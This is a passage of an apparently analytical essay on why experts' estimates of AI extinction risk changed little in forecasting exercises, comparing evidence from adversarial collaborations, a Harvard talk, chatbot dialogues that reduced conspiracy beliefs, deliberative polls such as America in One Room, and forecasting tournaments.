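Scientists in adversarial collaborations seldom change sides, even with shared data and years of joint work, but this isn't always stubbornness. One arbiter in the survey had never seen anybody entirely change their mind, and thought the results so far hadn't warranted it, because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. Kahneman likewise said that all three of his own empirical collaborations ended with messy results and wrong predictions on both sides. When the data favour neither theory, a rational person has little reason to adopt the other one, so the rarity of changed minds in these collaborations isn't enough reason to expect little from people arguing about AI risk in 2100.

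Better evidence of stubbornness comes from cases where people kept a belief after losing their reasons for it. Kahneman described experiments by the social psychologist Lee Ross, in which people judged whether suicide notes were genuine and received feedback on their accuracy. Those who got good feedback rated themselves as more empathetic, and they still did after the experimenters told them the feedback had been a mix-up, even though their careers didn't depend on the answer. Kahneman noticed the same thing in himself. After other researchers discredited the behavioural priming studies in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he publicly retracted the chapter but could not think of any important opinion he had changed as a result.

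The scientists also had the wrong kind of stakes for testing the stakes explanation. A forecaster paid under a proper scoring rule is rewarded for accuracy, but a professor known for a theory gains when the theory wins, and may lose standing by admitting to being only 60% sure of it. These projects therefore show that having a lot at stake doesn't make people change their views when the reward is for having been right all along, but they are much weaker evidence about rewards for accuracy.

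Superforecasters are in nearly the opposite position, because they have reputations for accuracy and usually no theory to defend. We should expect them to change their minds more easily than professors do, so commitment to a theory is a weaker explanation for why the skeptics moved so little on AI. The comparison with professors fits the concerned group better, since several of its members work on AI safety for a living.

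The scientists' questions also didn't resolve the way forecasting questions do. An experiment can show that a predicted burst of brain activity is missing, but nobody then officially rules that the theory is false. Forecasters who gave a 2% chance to an event that happened can't reinterpret their score, though they can still deny that the event matters for 2100. Skeptics who said that a finding of dangerous abilities would raise their estimates tenfold could say the same of such a finding. Recording their forecasts may not prevent this, since Treisman had also agreed beforehand that the results Kahneman expected would contradict her theory.

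Kahneman's happiest collaboration was with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admires the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They took six or seven years to write a joint paper, and colleagues on both sides objected to their working together. They became close friends and agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. But Klein still admired experts and Kahneman still criticized them, and Kahneman came to think that he had formed his own basic tastes in psychology by his early twenties. Two people can apparently understand each other very well and agree on a specific question without sharing a general outlook. An estimate of AI risk for 2100 may depend more on general outlook than on any specific question that can be settled by 2030.

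Onlookers may be easier to persuade than the adversaries. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the consciousness study, told the New York Times that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". Kahneman made the same point about priming, saying that the researchers never conceded, but that by 2022 everyone knew a graduate student would be unwise to stake a career on it.

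## Short exposures: a Harvard event and dialogues with chatbots

If onlookers are easier to persuade than adversaries, people who come to hear a talk should change their estimates more readily than FRI's participants did. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

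In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave to the same survey before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies developed it largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven probability bands, from under 5% to above 95%.

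The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in the median looks bigger because a median can jump a whole band when a few people cross a boundary. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher band the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Mean change, in points |
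|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all about the subject.)

Newcomers moved most, as the exposure explanation predicts, though the pattern is less smooth than the last column suggests. Fewer of the moderately familiar people went up, but those who did rose by at least 25 points on average, compared with about 20 for the newcomers. The clearest drop is between people who had heard a moderate amount and people who had heard a great deal. The experts' figure reflects two people who each went down by about one band. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, which is possible, but two people are weak evidence.

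### A puzzle about the people who already knew the arguments

Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between people's familiarity with the subject and their estimates before the event, although with 89 people they could have missed a small one. If hearing the case for worry usually raised a newcomer's estimate by 12 points, and the rise lasted, people who already knew the subject well should have arrived with higher estimates.

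The effect of a talk may fade within weeks, or people who keep reading may also meet objections that lower their estimates again. The newcomers may also have been unusual, since someone who knows little about AI risk but attends a talk with that title is probably already worried. If either of the first two explanations is right, a first exposure changes people's estimates without determining their later ones. That would fit the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where people who had all heard a great deal about AI risk gave estimates that differed by a factor of hundreds.

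The design also makes it hard to say how much of the movement came from the arguments. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the survey paper. There was no control group and no later survey. Attendees answered the second set of questions right after an hour with a speaker who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and some may have felt they ought to report a higher number, even anonymously. They had also chosen to come, and their median estimate before the talk was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption of unimpeded development, gave a median of 5%.

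The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone whose mind had just changed might decide they had known little, while someone who had heard nothing surprising might decide they had known a lot. This could produce part of the gradient in the table even if familiarity had no effect on how far people moved.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift, comparing the observed split, 29 up and 6 down, with a coin flip. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation, but the ratio would be the same if social pressure or a charming speaker with a bad argument had caused the shift.

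On the odds scale, the movement is not much larger than in FRI's project. The Harvard audience's mean odds rose by a factor of about 1.3, from about 1 to 1. In 2023, the concerned group's median odds changed by a factor of 1.33 and the skeptics' by 1.2. The Harvard change looks larger in percentage points because the audience started near 50%.

An hour apparently produced about as much movement as eight weeks. This is only weak evidence against the idea that movement grows steadily with hours, because the two groups were so different.

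### Written arguments

Other researchers have tested shorter exposures with a comparison that the Harvard survey lacked. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, both before and after reading one argument for worrying. In the largest poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

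One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was the third worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts concluded that its results looked a lot like those of the other arguments. If some people raise their estimate of extinction risk after reading about music, a small rise after a real argument may have little to do with the argument's content.

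The first round also included counterarguments under each argument. Of only 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. The overall direction reversed when the researchers removed the counterarguments. They called the project "small and scrappy", but what people see last, or whether anyone answers the objections, may matter a lot when they haven't thought about a question before. At Harvard, Soares was there to answer each objection himself.

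The least effective argument was that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%. A commenter on the post suggested that this number may have lowered many people's estimates, since the average respondent had started at 24%. The same argument should raise the estimate of a skeptic who starts at 0.1%, although superforecasters in the 2022 tournament saw several estimates of 5% and their median still ended far below that. Whether a fact raises or lowers someone's estimate depends partly on where that person starts, which an author writing for everybody can't know.

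Field tried written arguments on people who work in AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, who rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They then read a passage that took less than five minutes and rated the statements again. The survey software randomly gave each person one of four passages:

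- an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook;
- a warning about technology in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a Wired article about AI that did not mention extinction, as a baseline.

Concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and readers of the different passages reacted similarly. This is weak evidence that the arguments don't work, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and a sample that small could reveal only a large effect.

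Field also found that the least concerned people were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Among those who knew little about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

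Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only modestly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate the risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship. At Harvard, where everybody had chosen to attend the same talk, familiarity and initial risk estimates were unrelated.

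Some of Field's readers explained what they disliked about the passages. One complained that the author extrapolated naively from a graph, and argued that by the same logic Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer components, would eventually give us transistors smaller than physics allows. Someone good at arguing that AI is risky would have a reply, but the reader of a printed passage doesn't get to hear it, so the objection goes unanswered.

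### Chatbots that answer the reader's own reasons

A chatbot with the relevant facts can answer the different objections of thousands of people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used this to test the common view that people who believe conspiracy theories don't respond to evidence. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, each participant's reasons and instructed it to persuade them out of the belief. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A randomly chosen control group talked with the model about something else.

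Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. Costello and colleagues surveyed the first study's participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation.

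The exact figures above may shift a little, because *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explained that the rules for screening participants differed between the manuscript and the analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. In September 2026, they posted corrected data for 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, with a summary that still gives a reduction of about 20% lasting two months.

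Independent support also comes from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

Boissin and the same three researchers tested whether it matters who people think they are talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people chatted for two rounds with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and this made no significant difference. Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims. The study had no control conversation. The paper also reports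 no later survey, so it adds little on how long the effect lasts. Boissin and colleagues think the dialogues work because of the facts in them, and that a human who could gather and present the same facts as calmly would do as well, though they doubt that many humans could.

*Just the facts* tested eight versions of the dialogue in a further experiment with 1,297 participants and found that the effect persisted despite most of the changes.

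### Fit against hours

The chatbot studies produced larger changes in belief in eight minutes than FRI found in eight weeks. One natural explanation is that the chatbots responded to each participant's own evidence. Earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs were mostly generic. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found that about half of them used priming tasks, such as exercises that encourage analytical thinking, and that the effects were mostly small. A meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, summarised by PsyPost, found larger effects when the arguments addressed the specific beliefs that the researchers later measured.

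A cleaner test would hold the time constant and change only how well the arguments fit the person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) came close in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents personal details such as the participant's age, education and politics. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81% relative to a human opponent without them. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was 22%, which could easily be chance. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, the debates tended to push people further toward the side they had been told to argue.

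This backfire may be relevant to the AI exchanges, because FRI's participants spent many of their hours writing out and defending their own positions. Personal details are a crude basis for tailoring arguments, since knowing that someone is a 50-year-old Republican doesn't reveal why they doubt that AI will be dangerous by 2100.

Even well-fitted arguments have limits. Among people who called their conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world, Costello and colleagues found an effect of only about 6 points, with a confidence interval that nearly reached zero. People who trusted AI and institutions more also changed their beliefs more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment on economic misconceptions, provides similar evidence. Several members of FRI's concerned group had built careers on AI safety, and neither of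 FRI's groups put much trust in the other's judgment, so we would expect them to move less than the average conspiracy believer for both reasons.

The 2023 project's fortnightly calls, in which participants corrected each other's summaries, were at least as tailored to each participant as three rounds of dialogue with a chatbot, and they added up to about four hours. If tailoring were all that mattered, those calls should have changed people's estimates.

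The calls probably lacked facts that one side had and the other didn't. People who believe a conspiracy theory often rely on a particular claim about what happened, which anyone can check and find false. They have also probably never heard a patient answer to it, so the tailored argument is new to them too, and the experiments can't fully separate its effect from that of the facts. FRI's skeptics had already read the case for worry, and no known fact refutes their remaining reasons, such as that 2100 is too soon. One participant's doubt in 2022 about whether AI could understand causality could be checked, which may be why McCluskey's reading suggestion helped.

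Tailoring a discussion to the person probably matters more than its length when a disagreement rests on a mistake or a gap in their knowledge. Neither may matter much when the disagreement is about how much weight to give speculative arguments.

Even a very good exchange might leave most of the gap open. Participants in the chatbot studies started at roughly 80 on the scale and fell by about a fifth. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, which is generous, their odds fell by a factor of about 2. If every skeptic and every concerned participant moved that far toward the other side, the skeptics would go from 0.1% to 0.2% and the concerned group from 25% to about 14%. That would close about a quarter of the gap in log odds, three times what FRI's project achieved. Their odds would still differ by a factor of more than 80.

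An experiment could test this directly. FRI has the participants' written reasons, so a chatbot could respond to each person's own case, arguing for worry with the skeptics and against it with the concerned group. A random half of each group could instead read a general essay for the same length of time, and FRI could ask for everyone's estimates again two months later. FRI would need to recruit many more than eleven people on each side.

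## Deliberative polls

Testing a chatbot this way would take hundreds of participants, a comparison group and a second survey. Many deliberative polls have all of these, though they usually cover public policy rather than the chance of a catastrophe. James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who invented the method, starts from the fact that one vote in millions hardly ever matters. Most people therefore have little reason to study a policy question, and ordinary polls record opinions they have barely thought about. Fishkin wants to know what people would think if they had time, good information and a reason to pay attention.

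The organisers first draw a random sample of the population and survey it before anyone has seen any material. Everyone who agrees to take part gets the same briefing on the main arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with opposing views checks the briefing for balance. At the event, which usually lasts a long weekend, the organisers assign people to small groups at random, and a trained moderator leads each group through the arguments without revealing a view. The groups also write questions and put them to panels of experts who disagree with each other. At the end, everyone answers the original survey again in confidence. When they can, the organisers also recruit a control group, which answers both surveys without any briefing or discussion.

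Some theories predict that a weekend like this would push people further apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that members of a like-minded group tend to adopt a more extreme version of their original view, because most of the arguments they hear favour it and they want to fit in. Fishkin tries to prevent this by mixing the groups, balancing the arguments and never asking for a show of hands. The first team stage of FRI's 2022 tournament instead kept the two sides in separate teams, which may have hardened their views before they met. Comparing the forecasts that participants made alone with those they made at the end of that stage would show whether it did.

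### America in One Room

On 19 September 2019, 526 registered voters arrived in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, had recruited them along with a control group of 844. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares participants' answers before the event with their answers just before they left on Sunday.

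Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, using a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They spent the weekend in 90-minute sessions, alternating between discussion in groups of about 13 and questions to experts. If each subject got one session of each kind, participants spent about three hours on each subject, or an average of about 19 minutes per proposal.

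Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. For these, at least 15% of each party had taken the strongest possible position, at opposite ends of the scale, and most of the others with an opinion leaned the same way as their party's extremes. The average ratings for six of the 26 show the variety of what happened:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
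| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
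| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The parties ended significantly closer together, or on the same side, on 19 of the 26 proposals. The control group hardly changed.

Participants did more than meet in the middle, since both parties turned against the savings bond and warmed to the trade agreement. On refugees, Democrats moved further from the Republicans' original position, but Republicans moved toward the Democrats' position by a much larger amount. These shifts look more like people learning about the proposals than deferring to each other. Democrats, for example, worried about what some of their own party's proposals would cost. The scale probably also accounts for some of the narrowing between the parties, since Republicans who started at 2.68 on the savings bond had less room to fall than Democrats who started at 6.82.

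Across all 26 proposals, the average gap between the parties fell 23%, from 3.9 to 3.0 points. It fell by about a third on immigration but only 9% on the environment. The average is close to the 20% fall in FRI's 2023 project, though that project measured the gap in percentage points of probability rather than in ratings. The poll's organisers consider it a great success, but more than three-quarters of the gap remained.

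The people who started at 0 or 10 moved toward the other side on all 26 proposals. Some of this was inevitable, since somebody at 10 can only stay or go down, and careless answers alone would lower the average a little. But the control group would have shifted for the same reasons, and the difference between the groups was still significant on every proposal. Fishkin and colleagues suspect that people with extreme positions had heard the least from the other side. In Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, Fishkin writes that all 26 proposals showed significant depolarisation, "especially" among people with extreme positions, but in the journal article the figure of 26 applies only to those people.

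Democrats and Republicans also warmed to each other. On a scale of warmth from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. People with more extreme views on the issues warmed the most. So two groups can come to regard each other much more warmly while their disagreements narrow fairly modestly.

### Ten months later

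Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend in Dallas, participants had moved left on four of the five subjects and right on the economy. By July 2020, they had moved much of the way back. Their scores still differed from where they had started, but the effect of the weekend seemed to disappear once Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants' movement with the control group's over the same ten months.

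This does not trouble the organisers, who wanted to know what the public would recommend while the arguments were fresh. They expected people to return to their usual friends and news sources, in this case during a bitter presidential campaign. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that a better exchange would bring estimates of AI risk together permanently. FRI's participants also went back to colleagues who mostly agreed with them, and a narrowing in the final week might have disappeared by the following spring.

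The weekend seems to have had a lasting effect on voting. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a civic awakening. Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their opinions worth listening to, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. But in the researchers' analysis, participants' changes of view on the issues that weekend account for only about a 2% rise in the probability of voting for Biden, and the other parts of the awakening had no significant effect on whom they intended to vote for, so most of the difference is unexplained.

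### Discussion or briefing

America in One Room gave everybody the same treatment, so it can't show which part of the treatment worked. *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports an earlier poll designed to separate the effects of different parts. In March 2002, 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend discussing whether the local airport should expand its passenger service, keep it as it was or end it, and whether towns should share the property taxes they collected from new businesses.

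All participants received briefing materials on both subjects beforehand. On Saturday morning, eight small groups discussed the airport and eight discussed revenue sharing. They then answered the survey, swapped subjects for the afternoon and returned to both on Sunday. Farrar and colleagues assigned the order at random. By Saturday lunchtime, both halves had received the same invitation and briefing and had the same chance to talk to their families, so they differed only in what they had discussed that morning.

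Farrar and colleagues summarised opinion with indices from −1 to 1. Higher scores mean more support for voluntary or state-encouraged tax sharing over local control of taxes, or for expanding the airport's service over ending it.

| | Before | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing, groups that discussed it first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Revenue sharing, groups that discussed the airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
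| Airport, groups that discussed it first | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Airport, groups that discussed revenue sharing first | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Discussion clearly changed opinions on revenue sharing. The groups that had discussed it moved by 0.31, while the groups that had only read about it did not move. When the second set of groups then discussed it, they moved by 0.32 and ended in almost the same place as the first.

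Discussing the airport made much less difference. The groups that discussed it first moved twice as far as the others by lunchtime, but the gap could easily be due to chance. The Yale Daily News reported that 73% of participants supported expansion both before and after the weekend, though the share who strongly agreed fell from 49% to 41%.

Fishkin and colleagues (2021) cite the New Haven experiment, along with a later one by Sandefur and others, as evidence that people who only receive information hardly change their opinions. That holds for revenue sharing but fits the airport less well, because people who had not yet discussed it in their groups had already become somewhat less keen on expansion. Farrar and colleagues think most of the small shift on the airport came from reading the briefing and talking to friends and family before the weekend.

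They attribute the difference between the two subjects to how much people had already heard about each. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had published 74 articles about the airport and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times. According to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, other deliberative polls have also found larger changes on less prominent issues.

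### Hours and knowledge

The New Haven groups that began with revenue sharing moved by 0.40 over the weekend, and more than three-quarters of that change came by the end of the first session. The rest of the weekend, including another discussion on Sunday, added 0.09. This pattern matches McCluskey's impression of the 2022 tournament.

However, Farrar and colleagues did not vary the total time, since everybody attended the same weekend. They suggest that if poor public debate has left people entrenched in views they would not hold with full information, a deliberative poll lasting much longer than a weekend might still move them. This is a conjecture, like the hope for 1,000 hours of argument over AI. Citizens' assemblies do meet for longer, and one in British Columbia brought about 160 people together over successive weekends. But its members had to agree on a joint recommendation, so comparing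 them with participants in a weekend poll would not separate the effect of time from the pressure to reach agreement.

Farrar and colleagues also tested people's knowledge with eight factual questions. The average share of correct answers rose from 37% to 59%. On the two questions about revenue sharing, the groups that discussed it first went from 24% to 64% correct by Saturday lunchtime, while the others went from 27% to 34%. So the groups that learned more about revenue sharing also changed their opinions more. In earlier deliberative polls, too, the people who ended up knowing the most tended to change their views the most.

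This is some evidence that knowledge gains predict opinion change, but it doesn't show that the knowledge caused the change. People learned the facts and heard their neighbours' arguments in the same session. People who pay close attention will also tend to learn more and change their opinions more. Two questions are a crude measure of what somebody knows about local taxation.

Some of the facts probably still mattered. One question asked whether towns with the most valuable property have high or low tax rates, and they tend to have the lowest. Someone who learned this would have an obvious reason to view revenue sharing more favorably. FRI's skeptics had no comparable fact to look up in 2023.

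### What critics object to

The organisers start with a random sample, but the people who come are volunteers. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, 2,741 people in the treatment group for America in One Room completed the first survey, and 526 of them attended, or about one in five. In New Haven about one in eight attended, and a third of the participants had been to graduate school, compared with 22% of the people who were interviewed but stayed at home. The control groups don't solve this problem, because they include people who would never have attended.

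Fishkin and colleagues answer that the Dallas participants and the control group began with similar opinions of people who strongly disagreed with them, and did about equally well on five of seven political knowledge questions. That is reassuring about the participants' politics, but nobody directly measured how willing they were to change their minds. The volunteers probably moved further than the people who declined would have. FRI's participants were also volunteers, so this bias shouldn't explain why they moved less than the Dallas participants.

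The briefing may also bias the results. In Dallas, opinion moved to the left on four subjects out of five, and Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that views on immigration shifted markedly toward sympathy for immigrants despite the organisers' efforts at balance. Perhaps people who know more about immigration tend to become more sympathetic, or perhaps the briefing, the experts or being among strangers favoured one side in a way the advisory committee missed. Because everyone received the same briefing, the results would look the same either way. Giving different groups briefings approved by different committees would help to tell which explanation is right.

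Critics can also point out that Fishkin is a co-author of both papers on America in One Room and of the New Haven study. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes the deliberative poll as invented, "and more or less owned and operated", by him. The New Haven experiment is less vulnerable to this objection because it used random assignment, and its result for revenue sharing is too large to depend on small choices in the analysis.

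Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, developed a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applied it to a large randomised deliberative experiment. They did not find the hardening of views that Sunstein's theory predicts.

### Deliberative polls about AI

Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has also run deliberative polls about AI. The lab says in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* that there is a significant gap between the technology that companies are developing and the public's understanding of it.

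The largest of these polls was a forum on AI chatbots that the lab ran with Meta. *Navigating the Future of AI* lists 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported some substantial changes of opinion. People who had never used chatbots were at first much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive, but on most questions where users and non-users differed, the groups moved toward each other. FRI was hoping for this kind of two-sided convergence about AI, but these two sides differed more in experience than in theory, and non-users can learn a lot about chatbots from users in an afternoon.

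In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national poll on AI regulation. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing, health care and employment. The act is not about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, or about systems that might escape human control.

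A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for their users. Six companies took part, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial matters. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before it completed an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. The announcement doesn't give the hours people spent or their ratings before and after, so we can't compare the change in their views with that in Dallas. The lab planned a broader forum with more companies in 2026.

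Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. These questions are sensible for a company designing a product, but participants could change their answers completely without changing their estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

Organisers could run a more relevant poll on the lab's online platform, which hosted the forum on agents and uses an automated moderator instead of a human one. The lab has used it with up to 1,000 people in 104 small groups. Organisers could ask people for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, give all the groups the same balanced briefing, and randomly assign them to discuss the question for three, ten or thirty hours. This would directly measure the effect of discussion time, at least for the general public, without the cost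 of hotels and flights.

### What carries over to the AI risk exchanges

Deliberative polls count against the idea that the AI estimates stayed apart because participants spent too few hours on them. In Dallas, about three hours of deliberation per subject reduced the gap between the parties by almost a quarter. In New Haven, one morning changed people's minds about revenue sharing. FRI's skeptics spent far longer on a single subject in 2023 and barely changed their estimates.

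One reply is that people in deliberative polls usually start out knowing little, as the newcomers at Harvard did. Most New Haven residents had probably never thought about sharing property taxes, whereas for FRI's skeptics AI risk was more like the airport, a familiar issue. If that comparison is right, we would expect the skeptics' views to change only slightly, and the polls provide little evidence about whether a longer discussion would move people with settled views.

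But this doesn't fit Dallas very well. Immigration was one of the most prominent issues in American politics in 2019, yet opinions on it moved more than on any other subject. Fishkin and colleagues think this happened because partisans had formed their views from one-sided arguments and had never seriously considered the other side. In New Haven, the newspaper had covered the full range of common views on the airport. So having heard both sides of an issue may predict resistance to change better than having heard a lot about it.

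If that is right, FRI's skeptics, who had studied the case for worry, should have had little to learn from the other side. The concerned group may have been more like the partisans in Dallas, so a balanced briefing would have been an especially useful test for them. FRI could have asked skeptics and AI safety researchers to agree on one document and had everyone read it.

Such a briefing would be harder to write for AI risk than for the minimum wage. An advisory committee can check a claim about how many workers earn less than $15 an hour, even if its members disagree about what to do. A committee on AI extinction would have to decide how much space to give to arguments that one side considers decisive and the other considers speculation. Agreeing on the list of arguments, as FRI's two groups mostly did, would not settle how much space each should get.

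The polls also bear on the stakes explanation. Participants in New Haven received $200 for completing the weekend, whatever they answered, and nobody could score their opinions afterwards. They changed their minds anyway, so people evidently don't need a reward for accuracy to update. Fishkin and colleagues rely on work by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments to others. FRI's participants also had to justify their judgments, in writing and on calls. But voters have little attachment to a view on a tax proposal they first heard of last month, so the polls don't show whether money would help people update a view they have defended for years.

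Results from deliberative polls are hard to apply to AI risk estimates mainly because the polls asked about policy preferences. A Republican in Dallas who talked to someone with undocumented relatives could become less supportive of deportation without revising any belief about what it would achieve. They might simply care more about the people affected. In New Haven, participants moved toward the two options between local control and compulsory sharing, which gave both sides some of what they wanted. Neither sympathy nor compromise is a reason to change an estimate of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A concerned participant who comes to like and respect the skeptics may want a policy that suits them better, but should keep their estimate at 25% if the evidence looks the same as before.

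## Forecasting tournaments on questions that resolve

Entrants in a forecasting tournament give probabilities for events that will soon either happen or not, so the organisers can score everyone's answers, unlike those in a deliberative poll, where no event can prove a policy preference wrong. The best-studied tournament produced the first superforecasters. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran it from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, whose members included Tetlock and another psychologist, Barbara Mellers.

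IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers couldn't pick ones that suited their methods. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and whether the ratings agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011. Questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 109 days, ranging from 2 to 418. Forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked until a question closed.

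The project used the doubled version of the Brier score, so 2 is the worst possible score and a 50% forecast on a yes/no question scores 0.5. The researchers carried each forecast forward from day to day until the forecaster changed it, then averaged the daily scores. Anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the other people in their condition. Forecasters could therefore expect better scores if they answered whenever they thought they knew more than the others in their condition, and revised whenever an old forecast looked wrong.

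Forecasters received $150 or $250 for a season if they answered at least 25 questions, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters got a place on a leaderboard, and the top 2% each year became superforecasters and joined elite teams. So the stakes were reputational, and feedback arrived within months. Because everyone was scored the same way, the project can't show how much the stakes mattered, but many people evidently kept revising their forecasts for months without being paid for accuracy.

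### Training and teams

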